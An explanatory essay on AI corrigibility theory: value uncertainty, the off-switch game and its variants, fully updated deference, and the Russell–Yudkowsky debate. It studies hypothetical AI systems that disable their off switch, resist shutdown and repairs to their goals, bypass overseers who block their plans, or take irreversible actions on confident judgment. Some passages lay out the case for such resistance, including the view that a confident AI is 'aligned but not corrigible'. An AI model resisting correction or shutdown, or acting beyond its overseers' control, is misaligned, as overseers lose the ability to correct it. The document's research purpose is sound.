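# Loss of caution as an AI system becomes confident about values

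## Why doubt about values makes an agent cautious

In AI safety research, a system has value uncertainty when it has several candidate objectives and some confidence in each, rather than a single fixed objective. Some researchers want to build systems this way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) repeats three design principles from earlier work: the system's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of evidence about them. Such a system has reasons of its own to go slowly, check with people and let them correct it. But those reasons depend on its doubt, which may shrink as the system keeps learning about human preferences.

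Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of a river valley. The system can drain the valley for farms or turn the existing fields back into marsh, and either choice would be hard to undo. It is unsure which is right, so it drains a little, leaves the rest alone and checks with the council before any large step. After a year of surveys, records and argument, it is 98% sure that farmland matters more than marsh. Whether it still checks with the council depends on why it was checking before.

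In decision theory, a credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The agent's credence before it sees a piece of evidence is its prior, its credence afterwards is its posterior, and changing from one to the other is called updating. If the system starts at 0.5 on "farmland matters more" and a source that is right nine times in ten then tells it the same, its posterior is 0.9. An act's expected utility is the sum of the scores it might earn, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will earn that score. A standard agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

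A system deciding whether to drain a marsh may be unsure whether wheat would grow there, or what the residents want. Even if it knew both, it might not know whether the marsh birds matter for their own sake. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney, 2017) reserves the term "moral uncertainty" for this last kind of doubt, which concerns basic moral principles rather than morally relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a woman who knows exactly how many bed nets her £20 would buy but doesn't know whether it would be wrong to spend it on dinner instead.

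Value uncertainty covers both doubt about what people want and doubt about what is right. The residents can mostly report what they want, but nobody can report in the same way whether birds matter for their own sake. Evidence on that question includes arguments, experiences and intuitions, which MacAskill and colleagues call "moral information". The expected utility calculation is the same for both kinds of doubt, but the difference between them matters once the system has to decide whom to obey.

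### The valley in numbers

View A is that farmland matters more, and view B is that the marsh matters more. The system has credence p in A and 1 − p in B. Draining the whole valley scores +10 if A is right and −30 if B is right. Flooding the fields scores −30 if A is right and +10 if B is right. Draining half scores +6 either way. The system can also ask first which view is right. It then knows for certain and can choose the option that scores 10, but the delay subtracts 1 point, so asking scores 9.

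Acting fully on A has an expected score of

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.

That beats the compromise only when p exceeds 0.9, and beats asking only when p exceeds 0.975.

| Credence in A | Act on A | Compromise | Ask first | Worth of the answer, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.975 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
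| 0.99 | 9.6 | 6 | 9 | 0.4 |

At 98% the system has passed both marks. It drains the valley without asking, and by its own lights it is right to.

The thresholds are high because a mistake loses three times what success earns. With a penalty of 10, the system would drop the compromise at 0.8, and with a penalty of 300 it would keep it until about 0.987. The thresholds also apply to the agent's confidence, which may be a poor guide to how often it is right. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. An agent with the same confidence and error rate would turn down a sure 9 and drain the valley, for an average score of about −2.

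Tarsney describes two groups who reject this way of choosing. Some would have an agent follow the single theory it finds most probable, and others think an agent's moral beliefs have no bearing on what it ought to do. Under the most-probable-theory rule, the system would drain everything at a credence of 0.51, for an expected score of −9.6, so the choice of rule strongly affects when caution ends. One difficulty with expected utility is that it needs a common scale for both views. MacAskill and colleagues recommend plain averaging only where theories allow such comparisons, and borrow methods from voting theory where they don't. The exchange rate between the views also matters, since doubling every score under B raises the credence in A at which the compromise ends from 0.9 to about 0.947.

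### Compromise

A compromise is an act that is acceptable under several views but ideal under none. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the human yields 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee yields 100, and splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts as much as human welfare and that it counts for nothing. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but it is still the sensible choice because its value averages 73.5 across them, compared with 50 for either alternative. Susan should still split the drug if she is 97% sure that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, but above about 98% she should give it all to the human.

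A moral view can decide an agent's choice even when the agent gives it low credence, if the stakes under that view are high enough. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a robot that must pick one of two rooms, where a utilitarian view favours the left room by 1 point and a duty-based view favours the right room by 3. The robot's credences vary with the room, and for the right room its credence in the duty-based view is only 0.4. The right room still wins, by 1.2 to 0.2, when the points are weighted by credence. An agent can also reach a middle course without averaging views in this way. An AI safety textbook page titled *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that AI systems simulate a moral parliament, in which moral views act like delegates, partly because it would encourage compromise.

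Compromise ends when credence concentrates on one view. Until then, a system can keep compromising even if it has nobody to consult and will never learn more. If its credence stays at 0.8 forever, it goes on draining half the valley. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mentions that an agent that cannot learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if the average of the candidate objectives were its one fixed objective. The system half-drains the valley because that average rates this option highest.

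### Asking first

The value of an answer is the number of points the agent expects with it minus the number it expects without it. In the valley, a fully reliable answer is worth 4 points as long as the agent would otherwise choose the compromise. Once p passes 0.9, the answer is worth 40(1 − p) points, which falls to zero as p approaches 1.

It never falls below zero. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The proof turns on one inequality. Write f(j, k) for the utility the agent expects from act j in the cases where the evidence comes out as k, weighted by how likely those cases are. Then

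Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

An agent that sees the evidence before acting can pick the best act for each outcome, whereas an agent that acts first must pick one act to cover every outcome. Choosing after seeing the evidence can't do worse in expectation, and it does better unless the same act would be best whatever the evidence showed.

An agent can stop asking about values while still in doubt. Suppose the system's source is right only nine times in ten. Above a credence of about 0.988 in A, even a reply of "B" leaves the system more than 90% sure of A. It would drain the valley whatever the reply, so asking is useless even if it loses no points. If asking loses it 1 point, it stops at a lower credence, about 0.957. More doubt does not always lead to more asking, either. If the system can ask only once, it compromises instead of asking when its credence is between about 0.36 and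 0.64, because one fallible reply would not change its credence enough to make up for the points lost.

MacAskill and colleagues work through a larger case, in which the leader of a foundation must give $10 million either to malaria prevention or to campaigns for better conditions for hens. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, but if they do, the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as malaria prevention. She should pay up to $3.7 million for a certain answer, up to $2.3 million for philosophical study that is right 90% of the time, about $300,000 if it is right 75% of the time, and nothing if it is right 70% of the time. Her doubt is 1% in every case, but the 70% study would not change her grant, whatever it found. Researchers call an agent "fully updated" when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, though such an agent may still be uncertain.

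Keeping options open is valuable for the same reason. If nobody can answer today but the evidence will arrive within a year, and waiting costs 1 point, the system should wait until p passes 0.975, just as with asking. This threshold assumes that the system can't reverse its decision. If it could restore a drained marsh next year for 2 points and then collect the marsh's 10, draining at once would score 10p + 8(1 − p), which beats waiting as soon as p exceeds 0.5. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises concerns about an irreversible case, in which an AI agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The agent is quite confident that the plan is right and less than certain that asking would reveal people's real preferences, so it goes ahead without asking.

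Good's theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet these conditions. An agent that pays special attention to worst cases may turn down free evidence, because the evidence might mislead it.

A further problem is that an agent in doubt about norms may prefer not to resolve that doubt. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, imagines Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 or stake it on a coin flip for a mug worth 96. She doesn't know whether ordinary expected utility or a risk-averse rule is the correct way to choose, and an oracle will tell her for free. Both rules rate gambling without asking above consulting the oracle (48 to 40 under the ordinary rule, 24 to 22 under the risk-averse one). Russell looks for a rule that would send Rita to the oracle, but finds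 that a preference for knowing the answers to normative questions conflicts, in general, with a preference for knowing the answers to factual ones. This problem doesn't arise in the valley, because the system there doubts what the outcomes are worth, not how to weigh risks.

### Deference

Deference means letting a person stop or redirect the system even though it could go ahead. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without working against them. Deferring differs from asking, though the two are easy to confuse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents based on language models, lists them separately as deferral and clarification. In the valley, a system that defers lets the council make the decision instead of asking it a question and then deciding itself.

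An agent can value advice without being willing to defer to it. Suppose the system has credence 0.95 in A, and the council is right nine times in ten and gives its opinion for free. The system expects to score 8 if it acts alone, 6 if it hands the decision to the council, and about 9.2 if it hears the council and then decides for itself. It therefore has reason to hear the council but not to obey it. If the council says "B", the system's credence in A falls to about 0.68 and it drains half the valley, which is not what the council told it to do. As Neth explains, learning leaves an agent's options unchanged, whereas deferring removes some of them.

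An agent stops deferring when it thinks it will judge better than the person. In the valley, acting alone becomes better than obeying once p passes the council's reliability of 0.9, though free advice is still worth something until p reaches 0.988. Deference also depends on the agent believing that the person's values align with its own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that the standard theory of rational deference to experts assumes this alignment. If the system is unsure what the residents want, their word carries great weight. But if it is unsure whether birds matter for their own sake, the council's view is one among others, and a system that has studied the question for longer may well trust itself more.

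Once an agent is certain of its goal, a human veto gives it no new information about what that goal should be. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes such an agent as seeing human intervention as outside interference with no corrective value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalize the link between doubt and deference in the off-switch game, a model of a robot that can disable its own off switch.

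### Restraint from outside

Compromise, asking and deference all depend on what the agent believes about values, future evidence or the people around it, so a change in those beliefs can end any of them even if nobody else does anything. Rival value holders, separate agents who act on their own values and have some power to resist, can restrain a system even when it has no doubt. Suppose some residents are certain of view B and have the votes and lawyers to block a full drainage scheme half the time, but will put up with draining half the valley. If the full scheme is blocked, the system scores 0. A system certain of A then expects 5 from trying to drain everything and 6 from draining half, so it compromises. This restraint depends on the residents' power. If the system could get its way more than six times in ten, it would do better to try to drain the whole valley.

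## The off-switch game and how deference declines with certainty

In the valley, the system stopped deferring to the council once its credence in A passed the council's reliability. The off-switch game generalizes that comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed it in response to an old worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. They asked whether doubt about the goal removes that reason.

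The game has two players, a robot and a human, and one act that the robot could carry out. The act is worth U to the human, and U may be positive or negative. She knows U, but she can't write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's sole aim is to get her as much utility as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for instance after disabling its off switch. This scores U.
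- It can announce the act and wait. The human then allows the act, which scores U, or switches the robot off, which scores 0.
- It can switch itself off, which scores 0.

Waiting is the deferential move. Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an act worth U. A robot that waits expects E[π(U)U], where E means the average over the robot's own beliefs. A robot that doesn't wait gets the better of E[U], from acting, and 0, from switching itself off. The incentive to wait is the difference:

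Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

If Δ is positive, the robot leaves the off switch alone and waits for the human to decide. If Δ is negative and the robot expects the act to do more good than harm, it acts without waiting.

### A human who never errs

A perfectly rational human allows the act when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. A robot that waits for her therefore avoids every harmful case that acting at once would cause, and keeps every beneficial case that switching itself off would lose. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, and neither can be negative. If the robot gives some probability to harm and some to benefit, both gains are above zero and waiting is strictly best. This is Good's inequality again, with the human's decision as the free evidence, and it holds however confident the robot is.

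The gain from asking first can shrink as an AI becomes more confident about what a person wants. Neth gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. At first, Rob's beliefs about the hotel's value to her are spread evenly from −40 to 60. Booking outright has an expected value of 10, while proposing the booking has an expected value of 18, because Alice will turn it down if she would dislike the hotel. If Rob is instead 90% sure that she wants the hotel, with beliefs spread evenly from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the gain from doing so has fallen from 8 points to half a point.

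### A robot that is certain

Now let the robot be certain that the act is worth exactly u. There is nothing left to average over, so Δ = π(u)u − max(u, 0), which gives

Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u ≥ 0,

Δ = uπ(u) if u < 0.

(Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reverse these two cases in their paper, but their conclusion follows from the definition.) Neither expression can be positive. The first is zero only if the human is sure to allow a good act, and the second only if she is sure to stop a bad one. So a robot that is certain is indifferent about waiting for a perfect human and loses by waiting for an imperfect one. The calculation uses only the robot's beliefs, so a robot that is certain will make the same decision whether or not it is right.

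A machine should sometimes defer less as it becomes more certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler could neither recognise a fault in its driving nor respond sensibly to one.

### From doubt to certainty in numbers

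In most cases, the robot is less uncertain than Rob but not completely certain. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1, so that the act looks moderately good, and a standard deviation that measures the robot's doubt. We can then compare a human who always decides correctly with one who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, regardless of the stakes.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the act is harmful | Δ with a perfect human | Δ with a 5% error rate | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
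|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | +0.306 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | +0.025 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | −0.046 | 0.42% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | −0.05 | 0% |

The numbers come from a short formula. Let L be the harm the robot would expect to do by acting at once, counting beneficial cases as zero. With a perfect human, Δ is simply L. With a human who errs at rate ε, and a positive mean μ,

Δ = (1 − 2ε)L − εμ.

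As the robot's doubt shrinks, the gain from deferring shrinks with L towards zero, while the penalty for human error, εμ, stays the same. Deferring therefore becomes a loss well before the robot is certain. With a 5% error rate, the robot stops deferring at a standard deviation of about 0.88, when it still puts the chance that the act will do harm at 13%.

The formula also shows how reliable the human must be for the robot to defer. A robot with a standard deviation of 2 will wait for someone who is wrong one time in five. At 0.5, it will wait only for someone who is wrong less than once in 200 decisions. Similarly, in the first version of Rob's case, Rob should propose the booking unless Alice's answer is misleading more than about 31% of the time. In the second version, Neth calculates that the limit is about 1.2%. Making Alice more reliable would not guarantee that Rob asks her, because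 for any error rate above zero, Neth can make Rob confident enough to book without asking.

### Variance, responsiveness and mistaken correction

A person who errs 5% of the time regardless of stakes is a crude model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly use a human who errs more often when little depends on the decision:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

She is almost perfectly rational when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. When β is 1, she allows an act worth 1 about 73% of the time and an act worth 5 more than 99% of the time.

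For a robot with a normal belief of mean μ and variance σ² (the standard deviation squared), they prove that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the slope of the human's policy, or how much more likely she is to allow the act when it is worth slightly more to her. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. When the mean is positive, this means she presses the switch. The term |μ|Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if the same number of shutdowns happened at random. The other term is what it expects to gain because her decisions depend on the act's value to her, and this gain is proportional to the variance of the robot's belief.

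The formula also applies to the 5% human in the table. Her slope is all at U = 0, where she switches from nearly always stopping the robot to nearly always allowing it. When the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the credit for her responsiveness drops from 0.218 to 0.024. The penalty drops less, from 0.193 to 0.070, and never goes below 0.05.

A robot can also become harder to correct without becoming more certain. If the standard deviation stays at 1 but the mean rises from 1 to 2, Δ with the same human falls from +0.025 to −0.092, because a mistaken shutdown now loses more value. A robot with a mean of exactly 0 loses nothing on average from being overruled, so it will defer to any human who is even slightly more likely to approve the act when U is higher. It gains nothing from deferring to a human whose decisions are unrelated to U, including one who always presses the switch.

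### The cost of overstated doubt

A designer could make a robot more deferential by building in more doubt than the evidence supports, but the robot would be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a company that knows how preferences vary among its customers and sells a robot that gets a noisy reading of what one customer wants. The company could program the robot to treat that reading as noisier than it is, which would give the robot a stronger incentive to wait. In their calculations, customers got the most value when the robot's variance matched the variance that correct updating would give. Value fell more steeply when the robot had more acts to choose from, because a robot that is very unsure what someone wants will also struggle to pick the right act to propose.

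In the earlier example of the 5% human, if the correct standard deviation is 0.5 but the designer sets it to 2, the robot waits when it should act, and the customer gets 0.954 on average instead of 1. If the correct value is 2 but the designer sets it to 0.5, the robot acts when it should wait, and the customer gets 1 on average instead of 1.306. The loss from false confidence in this example is over six times the loss from false doubt, which is an argument for leaning towards doubt when the robot has only one act to consider. The extra doubt would not last, though. If a robot with normally distributed beliefs overstates the variance of the noise fourfold, it needs four times as many observations to become equally sure, and then it is just as hard to correct.

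### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

These results for an error-prone human assume a bell-shaped belief. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and allow any pattern of human error as well. They treat an irrational human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite preferences. With only two options, a mistake looks exactly like that. The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the chance that the act is good, its average benefit if so, its average harm if not, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of those cases. Acting at once beats waiting when

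(chance it is good) × (chance she wrongly stops it) × (average benefit)

is greater than

(chance it is harmful) × (chance she rightly stops it) × (average harm).

The robot has a reason to bypass the human only if she might block a good action. If she wrongly approves a harmful one, the outcome is no worse than if the robot had acted without asking. A confident robot will therefore bypass an overseer who often blocks good plans, but it has little reason to bypass one who approves nearly everything, even though her oversight is of little use.

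The more harm an act could do, the more confident the robot should be before it acts without deferring to the human. Suppose an act would bring either a benefit of 10 or a harm of 500, and the human is right 95% of the time in both cases. The robot should defer unless it is at least about 99.9% sure that the act is good. If it underestimates the harm, it will stop deferring at a lower level of confidence.

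Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who makes mistakes isn't someone who wants the opposite of what is good for her. They also point out that the robot in the 2017 version never learns anything about her preferences. In their game the human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers, and the robot uses them to estimate her utility function. Her choices contain random noise, so she errs mostly when two options are close. The robot then decides whether to carry out a new act, keep the status quo or defer to her. Their main result covers four cases:

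| | Perfectly rational human | Human who sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain robot | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is never best |
| Unsure robot | Deferring is always best | It depends on the robot's doubt and her errors |

A robot is "certain" here if it represents its estimate without any uncertainty, even if the estimate is wrong. A neural network that gives each option only a single score is certain in this sense. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty led to similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was better than none.

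The result in the top left cell of the table changes if each message makes the human any worse off. A robot that is certain will then never defer, even to a human who makes no mistakes. An unsure robot will defer only if it has enough doubt for the expected gain from waiting to exceed the loss. In the earlier example with a perfect human and a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain from waiting was 0.004, so a delay that reduced the act's expected value by half a percent would be enough to end deference.

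Some apparent errors come from conflicting values, which can leave a person unable to rank two options. In a later paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she has to choose anyway, she will look irrational to the robot, because she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. The robot could mistake a real conflict of values for unreliability and so defer to her less on those very questions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model must allow for options she cannot compare.

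A robot may also have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human when each of them knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Code for the old system does little damage on the new one, but code for the new system crashes a computer running the old one. If the assistant always waits for the human's decision, the pair scores 1 on average. If it waits only when it has code for the new system and otherwise runs the code without asking, they average 7/4.

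Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows can do as well as possible without ever waiting for her decision. In the original game, the human's only private knowledge is how much the action is worth to her, so a robot that learns her values completely has nothing to gain by waiting.

### Deference without doubt

Some researchers propose designs in which deference does not depend on uncertainty, so becoming certain about the task would not weaken it. Benavoli and colleagues' later paper proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's task, so that no amount of task value could outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks five separate objectives, with deference and keeping the off switch within reach above doing the task. It includes a proof that an agent that learns these objectives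 imperfectly has only a limited probability of breaking a safety rule.

However, the priority has to cover more than obedience. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot with a faulty objective and a fixed rule that it must shut down when told to. The rule works as long as the robot has to pass through a state in which someone can give the order, but the robot avoids that state when it can take another route.

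### What the game leaves out

The robot in the off-switch game already has the goal of doing what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is a hard and unsolved problem. The game also assumes that the robot can't influence the human's judgement. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use a more general model in which the agent first makes a decision that may affect whether the human asks it to shut down. Their example is a chatbot that can steer a conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave.

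Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed a single decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) explains that in a longer game, a robot that is switched off also loses later chances to learn and to be useful. Suppose the robot's estimate of the act's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the human judges the present act perfectly but ignores the robot's future work. She then has a 16% chance of switching the robot off. If that would end future work worth more than about 0.53, the robot does better to act without deferring to her.

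The other limit Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another way to find out what she wants, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide whether to act.

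## An agent that expects to finish learning

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, describes an AI that can keep itself running and learn what people value before it acts. If the AI expects to finish learning, it may have no reason to let people shut it down, even while it is still unsure what they value.

### Five options and a sixth

Arbital describes a hypothetical AI with three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each of which gives every possible outcome a score. The AI thinks each is equally likely to be the right one, and no single outcome scores well on all three. It also believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is right, so if it left the world to them, the outcome would score fairly well on that function. The AI begins to act on U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. They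 would be unlikely to do that if U₁ were right, so the AI drops U₁ and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

Arbital lists five things the AI could do next and then adds a sixth. The illustrative scores below compare them, where 100 is the best the AI could do if it knew the right function.

| Option | Score if U₂ is right | Score if U₃ is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
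| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursue an even mixture of U₂ and U₃ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave people in charge | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the AI had only the first five options, it would shut down. It would do so even though it thinks people are much worse than it is at pursuing either function, because they at least pursue the right one. In general, it prefers shutdown to the mixture when

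½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃),

where m is the outcome of the mixture and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were right. More doubt makes this easier to satisfy. With ten equally likely functions that have nothing in common, a mixture scores only 10, so people need to score only a little more than that. The functions do have to conflict, though. Arbital gives the example of an AI that is unsure whether paperclips or staples are valuable. It would do better to fill half the universe with each than to leave things to people, who would make few of either.

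Learning first scores 95 before we deduct 5 for the time and effort, because the AI will almost certainly find the right function. The net score of 90 beats shutdown's 60, and learning would still win with any expected score above 65 before the deduction. Deference was attractive because people's behaviour reflects the right function, but for the same reason the AI can learn the function by watching them.

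A designer might try to block this option by making the AI believe that it can't find out which function is right. Arbital explains why that is unlikely to work. If people behave differently depending on which function is right, the AI can learn from their behaviour. If they do things that score fairly well on every remaining function, the AI can't learn from this which one is right, but it can probably find something that scores even better on all of them. If their behaviour has no connection with the right function, the AI has no reason to leave decisions to them.

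### Resisting correction in advance

The AI in the table is still evenly split when it decides to avoid shutdown. It can't predict which function it will settle on, but it can predict that it will settle on one and that acting on it will be worth about 90. Arbital's more formal version of the argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced AI can foresee any change of mind that people can foresee in it, and that a rational agent acts now on conclusions it knows it will reach. Such an AI will therefore be as hard to shut down today as if it already had its final goal. Arbital suggests that human-level reasoning, or perhaps less, would be enough.

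The AI also has a reason to resist repairs to how it learns. Suppose the programmers realise that the true function was never among the candidates and try to add it as U₄. The AI gives U₄ no chance of being right, so by its own estimate a version of itself that acted on U₄ would achieve nothing. So it will try to prevent the change, just as an AI with a fixed goal would try to stop someone from replacing that goal.

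This assumes that the AI has a realistic chance of staying on. If a failed attempt would leave it with 40 instead of 60, perhaps because alarmed programmers would undo its work, it should resist only if it puts its chance of success above 40%.

### Doubt that no evidence can resolve

Some doubt about values may be permanent. As in the valley, an AI that can learn nothing more treats the average of its candidate functions as one fixed goal, so it can keep compromising indefinitely. Arbital adds that such an AI has no reason to defer, because it no longer expects to learn from people's decisions which function is right. If some middle course scores 70 on both U₂ and U₃, the AI would let people take over only if it expected them to score more than 70.

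A forum post titled *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* suggests that people who hope value uncertainty will make an agent cautious should look at how much the agent expects to learn. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. An AI that is evenly split between two utility functions has an entropy of 1 bit, but if no evidence will ever move it, its expected information gain is zero and it has no reason to wait. An AI that is 90% sure of one function has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits. But if it will hear a decisive answer tomorrow, it expects to gain all 0.47 bits, and waiting may well be worthwhile. The post also cites a theorem that an agent's expected information gain falls towards zero fairly quickly as it acts.

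### When the AI is right to go on

Some defenders of value uncertainty accept this reasoning but doubt that it describes a failure. If the right function is U₂ or U₃, and the AI's other beliefs are sound, then learning first is worth 90 and shutdown only 60, so people would lose 30 points by their own values if they switched it off. A comment on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible".

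On this view, resistance to shutdown harms people only if the AI is mistaken. It could be mistaken because its prior gave people's true values a probability of zero, as in Arbital's original example, where the true function is none of the three candidates. It could also reason badly from good evidence. This might happen because of a bug, though bugs threaten almost any approach to alignment, or because developers select AI systems more for effective action than for accurate beliefs. The problem of updated deference would then consist of a misspecified prior and commercial pressure, which researchers should work on directly.

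Other researchers agree with the diagnosis but think the main difficulty remains. If doubt doesn't keep an AI correctable once it has seen all the evidence, designers still need a learning procedure that would arrive at the right values given unlimited data. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they don't expect to have such a procedure. To infer values from behaviour, an AI needs a model of how people fall short of their own values, and with a bad enough model it will reach the wrong values however much behaviour it observes. These researchers wanted corrigibility to protect against that error, but value uncertainty doesn't provide that protection.

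There is still some room for optimism. The AI may be far from done learning during the period that matters. Cognitive science might improve quickly enough that the best available model of human values is always good enough to act on. Long before it learns everything else people want, an AI might learn that they want it to accept correction. And if somebody wrote down a reliable prior, they could run the learning process and inspect the result before giving it to a powerful agent.

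An AI could also assign some probability to its list of candidates being incomplete. Suppose that probability is one in a million. The AI then sees its programmers rush to shut it down in evident fear, which it would expect only one time in a billion if any function on its list were right, but half the time if the list were incomplete. It should now be about 99.8% sure that the list is incomplete, which would lead it to ask questions again. It is less clear whether it would also shut down, since it might prefer to keep running while it looks for the missing function.

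Arbital raises the same difficulty about any evidence that people could show the AI. The AI will revise its reasoning to account for the evidence and then trust the result. To defer, it would have to believe that its reasoning will reach the wrong conclusion even after accounting for that belief, and that people will do better. Arbital compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, who is excellent at predicting your choices, tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose, whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Arbital proposes this kind of self-doubt as a research direction but does not offer a design.

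### The exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated assistance games in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. In an assistance game, an AI's goal is to maximise a person's utility, which it has to infer from her behaviour. Russell, a computer scientist who co-authored the off-switch game, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The argument about updated deference comes from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

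The discussion began with whether anyone can build an AI that is uncertain about values. Alexander had written that modern training methods offer no obvious place to insert such doubt. Stuart Russell replied that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that future systems may combine it with parts that people can program. Yudkowsky granted that developers can train a system to pursue a precise goal in an environment they fully understand, such as a game, but said they don't know how to direct it at things in the outside world. For example, they can reward an AI for the paperclips a webcam shows, but not for the actual paperclips in front of it.

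Alexander had also suggested that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because someone must write the rule for learning values correctly the first time. Stuart Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress even though the algorithm isn't the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI will resist correction just as firmly as if someone had programmed those values directly.

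On the off switch, Stuart Russell described an AI that starts with a weak prior and converges gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. The sixth option begins with the AI watching and learning, and he saw no problem with that if it is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it and should let them decide. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which may be well before it is certain. He said it can predict that point and will protect itself until then. Russell's argument is convincing for an AI making a single choice, but weaker in the longer version of the off-switch game, where shutdown also ends the AI's future work.

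Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed most deeply about where the learning ends. Russell thought Yudkowsky's argument assumed an absurd prior, one that gave zero probability to everything except a few ways of filling the universe with paperclips. He argued that if the prior left out the true utility function but included one that would give people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky expected that any learning rule people now know how to state would end far from human values, and that an AI acting on the result would destroy everything of value. He added that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that is safe to leave in charge but that people could not correct.

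Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky is right if an AI can end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of human values, and that Stuart Russell is right if it can't. In the table, the AI expects 90 in both cases, so people can't tell from its confidence or its resistance which case they are in. Suppose its plan is really worth 90 to people if the true values were among its candidates and 0 if they weren't. People should then want a working off switch unless they are more than two thirds sure that the true values were included. If acting on the wrong values would lose them 1,000 points, they should want the switch unless they are more than about 97% sure.

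### A request to stop as evidence

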